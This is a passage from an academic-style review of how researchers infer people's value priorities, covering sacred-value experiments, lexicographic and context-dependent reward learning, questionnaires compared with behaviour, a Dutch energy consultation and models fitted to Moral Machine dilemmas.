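|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If the harm were infinitely bad, every figure in the middle column would be zero. Baron and Leshner acknowledge that people may treat a tiny probability as zero, which would make the priority strict above a threshold. But in their last experiment, the amount of harm also affected people's answers about protected values, which is harder to explain this way.

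Asking about a trade can itself cause offence. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) define a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as infinitely important, so that comparing it with money is taboo. They gave 228 people a story about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. On a seven-point scale, participants' outrage averaged 5.7 if the director deliberated at length and kept the money for the hospital, and 1.5 if he quickly saved the boy. Outrage averaged 3.4 if he saved the boy after long deliberation, even though he had made the choice they preferred. When the director had to choose between two boys, outrage was lower after long deliberation (3.2) than after a quick decision (4.4).

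These results matter for eliciting weights through repeated questions, because questions that narrow down the price of a life make participants do what they condemn in the director. Some may refuse to answer or give a protest answer. The taboo also varies between groups. In another of their experiments, trades such as buying votes or organs outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly bothered the 12 libertarians.

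The evidence supports two readings. The first is that protected values are true absolutes and call for a lexicographic model. Most refusals persisted after people were asked for counterexamples. Tanner and Medin (2004), in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, also found that wording the outcomes positively or negatively did not affect people with strong protected values about the environment, but had a robust effect on people with few such values.

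On the second reading, a protected value has a large but limited weight, and people answer "never" because no sufficient benefit comes to mind. The responses to small probabilities support this reading. The abstract of a review by Tetlock (2003) also supports it, reporting that people often accept a taboo trade once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values.

Bartels and Medin, in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, found that even the format of a question can reverse how protected values relate to the harm people accept. They gave 74 students problems such as whether to open a dam to save 20 species of fish if doing so would wipe out others downstream. Half of the students stated the largest loss they would accept, and those with more protected values accepted less harm. The other half answered yes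 or no to five levels of loss, and those with more protected values accepted more harm. Bartels and Medin suggest that the first format draws attention to the act and the second to the net benefit, while the underlying values stay the same.

The second reading fits more of this evidence, though most of the participants were students answering hypothetical questions. Neither reading fully captures a rule about actions. Baron and Leshner report that people who protect forests think they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if the purchase would change nothing. Lexicographic priorities over outcomes can't represent this any better than weights can, so a modeller would have to score the purchase itself.

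### Learning ordered rewards from comparisons

Hüyük and colleagues developed a method that infers ordered objectives from pairwise comparisons, without a list of values. For each reward function $r_i$, the probability that option $x$ is significantly better than option $x'$ is

$$P(x\succ_i x')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\left(r_i(x)-r_i(x')-\varepsilon_i\right)}},$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold for a difference to matter and $\alpha_i$ is the person's consistency. Swapping the options gives the probability that $x$ is significantly worse, and the remainder is the probability of a tie, $P(x\equiv_i x')$. The person prefers $x$ if it wins on the first reward, or ties on the first and wins on the second, and so on:

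$$P(x\succ x')=\sum_{i}P(x\succ_i x')\prod_{j<i}P(x\equiv_j x').$$

With one reward and a threshold of zero, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can fit the rewards and thresholds together. The fit also determines the order of the objectives, since any of them can end up first.

The first test used simulated cancer treatments and the white-blood-cell rule. After training on 1,000 comparisons, the ordered model correctly predicted 92.4 per cent of new ones, and a single reward predicted 89.1 per cent. The ordering may not account for the whole gain, because the ordered model could also learn a cap on each reward, as the simulated doctors' rule required. The single reward was a weighted sum with no caps. When the simulated doctors followed a weighted sum, both models predicted about 97 per cent, so the extra structure did little harm.

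The second test used US liver transplants from 2019, with 4,070 patients, 3,942 organs and 2,450,718 comparisons between possible recipients. The two features were a patient's need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and the extra days of life that the organ would provide. The single reward traded one day of need for about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. In the ordered model, the first reward depended almost entirely on need, at 0.0139 per day, so its threshold of 0.8944 corresponds to about 64 days of need.

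Hüyük and colleagues conclude that a patient whose need is greater by more than 65 days is guaranteed the organ, however much more another patient would benefit. In their fitted model, though, the probability that need alone decides who gets the organ is only about one half at 65 days, and it doesn't reach 90 per cent until the difference is about 220 days. Considering need before benefit does match US practice, where the sickest patients get the first offers and clinicians can decline an organ to wait for a more beneficial one. The model's ordering may therefore describe the procedure better than it describes any clinician's values.

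Lower priorities take many comparisons to learn because they matter only when all the higher ones tie. If one comparison in five is a tie at each level, the third priority can affect only 40 comparisons out of 1,000. In a simulation with ten ordered rewards and 10,000 comparisons, predictions stopped improving once the model had seven rewards.

Two short formulas with thresholds are easy to read, but the second can be ambiguous. In a strict ordering with efficiency first, sustainability counts only when efficiency is equal, so adding five times the efficiency score to the sustainability score changes no choice. Tolerances remove some of this ambiguity, because efficiency then varies among the options that count as tied. A labelled grounding fixes what each formula means and makes the search much smaller. Three known values have only six possible orders, so a researcher can test them all.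 Hüyük and colleagues list several earlier methods that learn only the order of given attributes.

### Learned constraints

A constraint is a top priority that is either met or violated, and the agent pursues its other goals only among the options that meet it. Hüyük and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Scobee and Sastry that infers constraints from demonstrations. The method requires the researcher to supply the agent's ordinary reward, because a detour is evidence of a constraint only if the direct route would have been more rewarding.

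Learning the reward along with the forbidden squares requires more varied demonstrations, because a square that nobody happened to visit can look forbidden, as in Shah and colleagues' grid world. A map of forbidden squares is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the agent would cross them for a large enough reward.

### Weights that change with context

Some choices that seem to rule out a weighted sum are explained more simply by weights that change with context. Suppose a driver takes the city route on workdays and the back road on Saturdays, with the highway always available. Choosing the city route requires an efficiency weight above 0.727, and choosing the back road requires one below 0.182. No single weight fits both choices, but a researcher who knows which day each was made can fit one weight for workdays and another for Saturdays.

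Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose extending value system learning in this way. The score that agent $j$ gives option $e$ in context $c$ is

$$A_j(c,e)=\sum_k w_{jk}(c)\,A_k(e).$$

The grounding $A_k$ is the same for everyone in every context, and only the weights vary. One part of the program learns the grounding from experts' value-specific comparisons. The other learns a function that maps features of the context, such as whether a trip is for business or leisure, to each agent's weights. The proposal prioritizes the grounding during training, as in the researchers' work on societies. They had not yet implemented it but planned to test it on real route choices.

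The main drawback is the amount of data needed, since each agent has to make choices in several contexts and someone has to record the context each time. The Swiss rail survey would not be enough, because it covered only one kind of trip per passenger. A flexible model could also become hard to interpret. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that it might assign different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, and suggest using clusters or explicit rules to limit the number of contexts. This limit also helps prevent overfitting, since a model that treats every trip as a new context can explain almost any inconsistency. Within each context, the model is still a weighted sum, so it can't explain why a driver prefers the ring road to both the motorway and the country lane on the same day.

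Priorities can also depend on context in an ordered model. In another cancer simulation by Hüyük and colleagues, the doctors' first priority was either shrinking the tumour or limiting side effects, depending on whether the patient was under 40. The method used 1,000 comparisons to estimate the age at which the priorities switched and how abruptly they switched. These two estimates are easy to interpret, but the researchers had specified in advance that age mattered and what form the switch would take.

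## Stated priorities against priorities shown in behaviour

A researcher can also ask people what their priorities are. Psychologists have done this with questionnaires for decades and compared the answers with what people do. The answers are only loosely related to behaviour, so a program that has both a person's stated priorities and a record of their choices will often find conflicts between them.

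### How questionnaires measure priorities

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes two questionnaires that measure ten broad values. These include security, power, benevolence (the welfare of people one knows) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). The older one, the Schwartz Value Survey, has 56 or 57 items, such as equality and pleasure. People rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to 0 (not important) and −1 (opposed to their values). A value's score is the average rating of its items.

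The Portrait Values Questionnaire suits children and people who are less used to abstract questions. Respondents read descriptions of 40 people, such as someone who wants a lot of money and expensive things, and rate how much each person is like them. They are not told that the questionnaire measures values, which may make them less inclined to give the admirable answer.

Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating across all items. Suppose one person rates benevolence 6 and averages 5, while another rates it 5 and averages 3. The second person gives benevolence a higher priority, because it is 2 points above their average, compared with 1 point for the first person.

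Such ratings can't serve directly as value weights. Suppose a driver rates efficiency 6 and sustainability 2. Dividing each rating by the total gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which favour the city route over the highway. If the scale ran from 1 to 9 instead of from −1 to 7, the same answers would be 8 and 4, giving weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which favour the highway. The ratings also don't show how much fuel the driver would burn to save a minute, and a model with non-negative weights can't represent a rating of −1.

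### How well the answers predict behaviour

Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, tested all ten values in three studies. For each value they chose actions that should mainly express it and measured how often people performed them. According to Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, each set of actions correlated most strongly with the value it was meant to express. The relations with behaviour were strong for stimulation and tradition, moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence.

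People can care about a value even when it is only weakly related to their behaviour. Most people lock their doors and look after a sick relative, whatever their priorities, because it is prudent or because others expect it. When nearly everyone does something, researchers can't use it to tell who holds the underlying value most strongly.

Schwartz gives correlations for three kinds of behaviour.

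| Behaviour | People | Most positive correlation | Most negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a money game, Israel | 90 | Benevolence, 0.38 | Power, −0.37 |
| Voting centre-right instead of centre-left, Italy | 2,849 | Security, 0.20 | Universalism, −0.28 |
| Political activism, France | 1,244 | Universalism, 0.28 | Security, −0.31 |

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If both measures are normally distributed, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher value score will show more of the behaviour about 60 per cent of the time. This is not much use for predicting what one person will do, but it compares well with other predictors. In the Italian study, income, education, age and gender each correlated with the vote at less than 0.08, and values explained almost three times as much of the variation as the five standard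 personality traits.

Looking at two values together can reveal more than looking at each alone. In the money game, the cooperative choice was to keep the equivalent of one euro and give 80 cents to an unidentified partner, which meant giving up 20 cents. Schwartz divided the players into four groups, according to whether they were above or below the median on benevolence and on power. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87 per cent cooperated, compared with 35 to 43 per cent in each of the other groups. If cooperation followed a simple weighted sum of the two values, players low on benevolence and high on power would cooperate least, and those high or low on both values would fall in between. The results look more like a rule that requires both high benevolence and low power, but with 90 players in four groups they are too imprecise to settle the matter.

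Larger studies support the general pattern. Joyal-Desmarais (2024), in *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, used four datasets with 176,216 people in 78 countries. People with values and traits focused on others generally reported more helpful behaviour and attitudes and fewer harmful ones. Those focused on themselves tended to report more of both the helpful and the harmful, although the link with helpful behaviour varied a lot between countries. *Perceived significant others' values* reviews earlier work and reports that immediate circumstances and the wider culture can each strengthen or weaken the link between values and behaviour.

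Much of this research relies on people's own reports of what they do. Someone who wants to appear generous may exaggerate both the value and the behaviour, which makes the two look more closely related than they are. *Human values and digital citizen science interactions* (Palacin, Ferrario and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing questionnaire answers with the usage logs of an environmental monitoring app in Finland. In the year-long study of 85 people, those who valued openness to change more tended to browse other people's submissions, while those with stronger security values mostly opened the app when they had something to submit.

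### Why stated and observed priorities differ

A driver might rank sustainability above efficiency in a questionnaire but take the fast city route every weekday. The table lists five possible explanations, each with a different prediction.

| Cause | What may have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Social desirability | The driver thought that sustainability was the better answer | A different ranking in an anonymous survey |
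| Constraint | The driver has to reach a school by 8:30 | More frugal routes on days without a deadline |
| Habit | The driver chose the route years ago and hasn't reconsidered it | A lasting switch after roadworks force a new choice |
| Different meaning | The driver thinks of sustainability as buying less, not burning less fuel | The driver's own judgement of which route is more sustainable |
| Error in the inference | The driver has an electric car, and the researcher used petrol consumption | A check of the scores against the actual car |

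Only the first explanation implies that the questionnaire answer was insincere. An agent acting under constraints or out of habit still holds the stated priority, and under the last two explanations the conflict may disappear once the researcher corrects the grounding.

Averages across people can also hide a link between values and behaviour. Skimina and colleagues describe behaviours that express opposite values in different people. One person might join a choir for novelty and another to keep up a family tradition. These effects would cancel out, so choir membership would correlate with neither value, even though values motivated both people. To get closer to the moment of choice, the researchers asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing and how important nine values were during the activity. They distinguish these momentary priorities from lasting ones.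 For example, a driver can care about sustainability in general but not think about it on the way to work.

Behaviour can also influence stated values. Schwartz notes that people typically come to care more about values they can easily pursue and less about those they can't. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more. Power and security are exceptions, which people value more when they are hard to attain. A driver who has to drive fast might come to rate efficiency more highly, and the questionnaire would then match the behaviour without having predicted it. Schwartz cites experiments that give better evidence that values affect behaviour. In these, drawing people's attention to a value they already held made them more likely to act on it.

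### Points and reasons in a Dutch consultation

Asking people to explain particular choices falls between a general questionnaire and pure observation. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, studied a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. In April and May 2020, 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies. They could then write a reason for each policy they had supported, and 876 of them wrote a total of 3,229 reasons. Four annotators identified the values in these texts. The researchers kept five that appeared often: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

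Their simplest method uses only the points and a table of which values are relevant to which policies. The researchers entered a 1 wherever at least 20 reasons for a policy mentioned the value. A value's score is the sum of the points the participant gave to policies with a 1 in that value's row. The last column shows the scores for a participant who divided the points as in the first row.

| | Municipality takes the lead | Inhabitants do it themselves | Market decides | Large-scale generation in a few places | Energy storage | Major energy supplier | Score |
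|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points** | **10** | **20** | **30** | **20** | **0** | **20** | |
| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Cooperation, for example, gets 10 + 20 + 30 + 20 = 80. The estimated ranking is cost-effectiveness, cooperation, nature, leadership and self-determination.

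Much of this ranking comes from the table rather than the participant. As Liscio and colleagues acknowledge, cost-effectiveness always comes first, or ties for first, because it has a 1 for every policy. Nature never ranks below self-determination, because every policy linked to self-determination is also linked to nature. The first two policies have a 1 in every row, so points given to them raise all five scores equally and don't affect the ranking. On average, participants gave these two policies 51 of their 100 points. Someone who gave all 100 to "inhabitants do it themselves" would appear to care about all five values equally.

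### Using the reasons

The opposite approach ignores the points and counts how many of a participant's reasons mention each value. Liscio and colleagues also tested three ways of combining the two sources.

One method uses the participant's reasons only to break ties. For example, with points of 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0, leadership and cooperation both score 80. If the participant's reasons mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation ranks higher.

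Another method corrects the table for each participant. Suppose the participant in the table above gives only one reason for the 30 points given to the market, that companies and residents need to work together. The estimated ranking puts cost-effectiveness above cooperation, but this reason doesn't mention cost. The method therefore treats cost as irrelevant to this person's support for the market and changes the market's 1 for cost-effectiveness to a 0. Cost-effectiveness falls from 100 to 70, and cooperation, still at 80, ranks first.

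The third method compares a participant's reasons for supporting different policies. If someone supports the municipality taking the lead because they value leadership, and action by inhabitants because they value self-determination, the method removes self-determination from the first policy and leadership from the second. Oddly, a value the participant never mentioned keeps its full score, because only values mentioned somewhere can lose points.

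Both ways of correcting the table delete links without adding any. A participant who supports energy storage for the sake of cooperation gains no cooperation points, because the table has a 0 for that link and neither correction changes it.

To evaluate the methods, two people who knew the consultation read each participant's points and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to that participant. They could also call the values equal or say they didn't know. The table shows how often each method matched their judgements. The combined method first compares reasons across policies, then corrects the table within each policy, and finally breaks ties.

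| Method | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Where both agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 23.0% | 29.4% | 27.0% |
| Reasons only | 60.0% | 50.5% | 68.9% |
| Reasons break ties | 38.7% | 36.9% | 44.3% |
| Reasons correct the table | 55.0% | 44.9% | 59.8% |
| Reasons compared across policies | 21.3% | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Combined | 63.0% | 50.9% | 71.3% |

The combined method agreed with the evaluators 2.64 times as often as the points-only method, which is good evidence that the reasons contain information that the points and the table miss. The evidence that the points add anything to the reasons is much weaker, because the combined method led reasons alone by only three of the 122 comparisons in the last column.

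The evaluators are also an uncertain standard. They gave the same answer in only 45 per cent of the 269 comparisons that both judged. They read the same texts in which annotators had already found the values, so a method that counts those values has an advantage over one that doesn't. The researchers chose pairs of values on which the methods disagreed, so the percentages don't show how accurate each method would be on ordinary pairs. Liscio and colleagues think the most effective check would be to ask the participants whether the rankings were right, but nobody did this.

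The choice of method would matter to the municipality. On average across participants, the method using reasons alone ranked leadership first, while the combined method ranked cost-effectiveness and nature highest and leadership fourth. The two methods nevertheless matched the evaluators' judgments about equally often.

### Choosing whom to question

When a participant's points and reasons conflict, a program could ask them about it. Since it can't question everyone, Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the people whose two rankings differ most. They measured the difference by adding 2 for each pair of values in opposite orders and 1 for each pair tied in only one of the rankings. With five values, the maximum is 20.

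The researchers simulated the questioning by using the existing annotations as answers. They trained a Dutch language model to recognise values in the reasons, starting with the labelled texts of 10 per cent of participants. In each round, the program chose 39 more people and received the correct labels for their reasons. For comparison, the researchers also tried choosing people at random and choosing the texts the model was least certain about.

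The strategy did no better than either alternative. With all three, the model came close to its best performance after learning from about 30 per cent of the reasons, and the estimated value rankings improved at a similar rate. One problem was that the program tended to choose people who had written very little, which gave the model little text to learn from. It chose them because their reasons-based rankings had many ties, which made their two rankings look very different.

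Large differences were also common. The average was 8.0, compared with an expected average of 10 for two unrelated rankings without ties. Error in the inference is a more likely explanation than participants' reasons having almost nothing to do with what they supported, because the table fixes so much of the points-based ranking in advance.

### Whether reasons are good evidence

Liscio and colleagues draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler to justify giving reasons priority over choices. On his account, valuing something partly means treating considerations about it as reasons for action when they are relevant. In *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, an earlier version of the study, Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alice, who values online privacy. They would expect her to bring it up when friends discuss careless use of social media.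 She may still put recognition ahead of privacy when she shares a photo of her conference talk. But if she never treats privacy as a reason when she deliberates, she probably doesn't value it.

This supports a weaker conclusion than the methods need. Alice's silence is informative because it lasts through many relevant discussions, whereas the method that corrects the table treats a single omission as proof that a value was irrelevant. People leave things out of a text box because they seem obvious or because one reason is enough. Scheffler's account is also about whether someone values a thing at all, whereas counting mentions is meant to show how much they value it. By that count, a participant who adds "and it shouldn't cost too much" to five different reasons would appear to care more about cost than one who wrote a single passionate paragraph about the landscape cares about the landscape.

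The main argument for trusting actions instead is that they require giving something up. A driver who takes a slow, frugal route gives up time, which praising frugality doesn't require. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices for this reason. However, the argument doesn't apply to the points in the Dutch study, because participants gave up nothing by dividing them. The study therefore compares two kinds of statement and can't show whether statements or actions are better evidence. Actions are also ambiguous. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who installs solar panels, whose motive could be sustainability, saving money, both or neither. The obvious way to find out is to ask.

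A more serious objection is that people may make up their reasons after they choose. If Haidt is right that intuition drives most moral judgements, a written reason may be a plausible defence of a choice that had other causes. Liscio and colleagues reply that they are interested in deliberation as a way to support and legitimise public participation, not in modelling how individuals make moral decisions.

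The Dutch data are compatible with the objection. Participants wrote their reasons after dividing the points, and the reasons often resembled the policies. Leadership accounted for 349 of the 604 value labels attached to "the municipality takes the lead", and self-determination for 305 of the 590 attached to "inhabitants do it themselves". People may have supported these policies because they held those values, or they may have restated the policy when asked for reasons. Researchers could test this by checking whether the reasons improve predictions of the same people's choices on a new question, compared with predictions from their first choices alone.

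Whether a stated reason caused a choice matters more for some purposes than others. A council can use a reason that a citizen is willing to defend in public, even if it didn't cause the citizen's choice. A program that acts on the citizen's behalf has to predict what they would choose next, and an invented reason could make those predictions wrong.

People's stated reasons are probably safest to use for settling questions that their choices leave open, such as how much weight a driver in Roadworld gives to sustainability relative to efficiency. If a driver always explained their routes by fuel consumption, that would be some evidence that they value sustainability. A false explanation would hardly change the program's predicted routes on the existing roads.

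### Language models

Researchers can also compare stated and shown priorities in language models, as *Mind the Gap* does. A model has no daily obligations, such as a school run, that could explain a discrepancy, but the format of the question can produce one. A model that has to choose between two answers, when it would otherwise have answered "it depends", could appear to contradict its stated ranking.

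Like the Dutch points, a model's answer to a written dilemma is a statement about what to do. Repeated games come closer to behaviour, since a choice in one round can affect the next. Even in these games, a mismatch between the model's choices and its stated priorities could come from poor planning instead of different values.

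## Models of moral judgement fitted to driverless-car dilemmas

People can answer a written dilemma in seconds, so researchers can collect far more answers than recorded journeys or interviews. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

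### What visitors saw

Each dilemma shows a car whose brakes have failed. It will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. The visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five members, drawn from twenty characters, including a baby, a girl, an elderly man, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Visitors know exactly who is in each group and who will die, information that a real car would not have.

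A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, young against old, women against men, fit against less fit, and higher against lower social status. The website also varies three circumstances at random: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Together these make about 26 million possible dilemmas. The thirteenth dilemma has a random mixture of characters.

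The participants volunteered, so they aren't a representative sample of their countries. Awad and colleagues think the sample resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people who are likely to use driverless cars first. About a fifth of the participants (492,921) also filled in a survey about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any average preference.

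The study measures each preference as a difference between two probabilities. The difference for age was 0.49, meaning that when young characters faced old ones, visitors spared the young about 75 per cent of the time and the old about 25 per cent. The difference for staying on course instead of swerving was only 0.06.

These differences depend on the mix of dilemmas, so they are not value weights. In the main data, a dilemma about gender always set women against men. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal representation to dilemmas with the same kind of character on both sides would halve the effects of gender, age, fitness, status and species, without any change in people's priorities.

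### From characters to weights

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, estimate weights for individual visitors. Their model predicts a choice in four steps:

1. List the characters that each choice would save, and circumstances such as crossing on a red light.
2. Convert the list into counts of 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" or "doctor", using a table of ones and zeros.
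3. Multiply each count by the visitor's weight for that feature and add up the results.
4. Turn the difference between the two totals into a probability of swerving.

The last step applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. The conversion table, which the researchers made by hand, acts as a grounding. It is the same for everyone, and the program learns only the weights.

Suppose the table had just four features, with invented weights. If the car swerves, it saves a girl and a woman crossing on red. If it stays on course, it saves three old men crossing on green.

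| | Weight | Swerve: girl and woman saved | Stay: three old men saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1.0 | 2 | 3 |
| Young | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | −0.4 | 0 | 3 |
| Crossing on red | −0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **2.2** | **1.8** |

The difference is 0.4, so this visitor swerves with probability 0.60. A visitor with the same weights except for a zero on "old" would give the three men a total of 3.0 and swerve with probability 0.31.

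These weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one, unlike value weights. The features describe the people saved rather than the values served by saving them. The table determines which characters count as young, but a positive weight on "young" could reflect concern for the years of life at stake, for vulnerability or for innocence. Those values would lead to different choices about a terminally ill child, but the Moral Machine has no such character.

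### What the group adds

Kim and colleagues fit the model to eight judgements per person. Eight choices between two options can't determine 18 weights, so the model fills the gap with information about other people. It assumes that each person's weights come from a normal distribution for their group:

$$\mathbf{w}_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{w}^g,\;\Sigma^g).$$

The group's average weights are $\mathbf{w}^g$. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who give a high weight to infants also tend to give one to pregnant women, a choice about an infant is evidence about both. The model is hierarchical because it estimates the individuals and the group at the same time:

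$$P(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{w}^g,\Sigma^g\mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; P(\text{answers}\mid\mathbf{w})\;P(\mathbf{w}\mid\mathbf{w}^g,\Sigma^g)\;P(\mathbf{w}^g)\,P(\Sigma^g).$$

The first factor favours weights that predict each person's answers, and the second favours weights that are typical of the group. The last two factors are the researchers' starting assumptions about groups.

A simplified case with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the group's average weight on "young" is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. One member's eight answers, taken alone, suggest a weight of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.9. If the errors are roughly normal, the best estimate averages the two figures in proportion to their precision:

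$$\frac{0.8/0.3^2+2.0/0.9^2}{1/0.3^2+1/0.9^2}\approx 0.92.$$

The estimate stays close to the group's average because eight answers are weak evidence. With 80 answers pointing the same way, the standard error would shrink to about 0.28 and the estimate would rise to about 1.43.

To test the model, Kim and colleagues sampled 10,000 visitors who had completed a session. They trained it on each person's first eight judgements and used it to predict the other five. They varied the number of people in the group from 4 to 128 but always used eight judgements per person, so the test doesn't show how quickly accuracy improves as one person answers more questions.

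The model's predictions improved as the group grew. A version that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve, because it didn't use other people's answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between these two models to the group level. They also compared two models that gave everyone the same weights, one with a weight for each character and one with a weight for each abstract feature. The gap between those two shows the benefit of the table, which lets a choice about a female doctor provide evidence about male doctors and other women. The paper graphs all these accuracies without stating the figures.

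A normal distribution has a single peak, so it suits a group whose members vary around a common view. In a group split into two opposed camps, the model would pull its estimates for people who gave few answers towards a middle position that nobody holds. The clusters that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted to train passengers avoid this problem but don't capture differences within a cluster. Kim and colleagues suggest using countries or cultures as groups. Awad and colleagues' results give this some support, since 130 countries fell into three broad clusters. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan and Indonesia than in the mostly Latin American one.

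The model also predicted which dilemmas people would find hard. The 1,727 American visitors answered faster when the predicted probability was far from one half. Kim and colleagues propose using response times to learn weights more quickly, since a slow answer suggests that the two options were close. However, the visitors answered at home, so a slow answer could also mean that someone was distracted. The researchers excluded only answers that took more than two minutes.

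Kim and colleagues do not settle how a car should combine many people's weights into one decision, but they point to a voting method that three of them had helped develop.

### Interactions between features

A weighted sum may still be the wrong formula, however well a researcher estimates the weights. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for its errors in 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions about two groups of pedestrians. Their starting model gives a group the total

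$$v=\sum_i u_i l_i+\sum_m \lambda_m f_m,$$

where $l_i$ is the number of characters of type $i$ and $u_i$ is the worth of one of them. Each $f_m$ is 1 if a principle applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't. The model has two principles, a penalty for having to swerve and a penalty for crossing illegally.

Testing every possible combination of features was impractical, since a simple description of the dilemmas yields more than 11,000 three-way interactions. The researchers instead trained a neural network on the same decisions and looked for dilemmas where its predictions differed most from the simple model's. They compared the two models with each other because the largest gaps between a model and the data are often noise. If $y$ is the observed result, $f$ the true tendency and $g$ the simple model's prediction, the average squared gap is

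$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]+\sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the worst case, 99.4 per cent of 649 answers sacrificed four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 per cent did so. The network had ignored the odd result and predicted 17 per cent.

Comparing the simple model with the network revealed a real error in the simple model's predictions for dilemmas where the car could either hit a human crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. The simple model added the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing, and their sum outweighed the higher value it gave the human. In one such dilemma it predicted that 70 per cent of people would sacrifice the human, but only 30 per cent did. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans in any dilemma between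 humans and animals. They repeated the process four times, adding further contrasts and then combinations of two and three features.

| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two principles only | 63.0% |
| Worth of characters only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With contrasts such as human against animal | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
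| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Majority answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is an upper limit for models that don't know who is answering. It is slightly too high, because the researchers scored it on the same answers they used to find each majority. A model with personal weights could exceed it, since it could predict who will disagree with the majority.

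Together, the additions improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, or about one decision in 80, so the simple sum is a good summary of most answers. But the errors were systematic, and Agrawal and colleagues confirmed three of them in new experiments.

Participants' preference for saving humans over animals was weaker when the human was a criminal. When the alternative was a dog, they saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than those for an ordinary man, an old man or a homeless man. Assigning criminals a low worth did not explain the Moral Machine data well enough, so the model had to exclude them from the general principle that favours humans.

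Another interaction concerned children. Suppose a girl faces an old woman in one dilemma, and a second dilemma adds an adult woman to each side. This adds the same amount to both totals, so the starting model predicts no change. People treated the two dilemmas alike when the girl was crossing legally, but when she was crossing illegally, adding the adult made them less willing to save her side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break a rule but blame an adult who is with them. Kim and colleagues' table includes a count of all pedestrians crossing on a red light, so their model could predict this change. But it would also predict a change when the old woman is crossing illegally, although people's choices did not change in that case. In the new experiment, three of the four expected differences were statistically significant.

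The remaining error appeared in dilemmas without a crossing signal. When the car was heading for a woman or an athlete, participants saved them at a rate about midway between the rates for legal and illegal crossings. When it was heading for a man or a large person, participants treated them almost as if they were crossing illegally. The researchers conjecture that participants used the ambiguity to justify saving the person they already preferred.

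The final model is still a weighted sum, because each combination is now a feature with its own weight. These results are therefore stronger evidence against the original table than against using a weighted sum. They do rule out a single weight for illegal crossing that applies to everyone in every dilemma.

### The missing third option

A model can predict people's choices accurately and still misrepresent their values if the questions force them to express preferences they reject. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine's questions do this. For example, a visitor who thinks a car should ignore gender still has to choose whether it spares a man or a woman.

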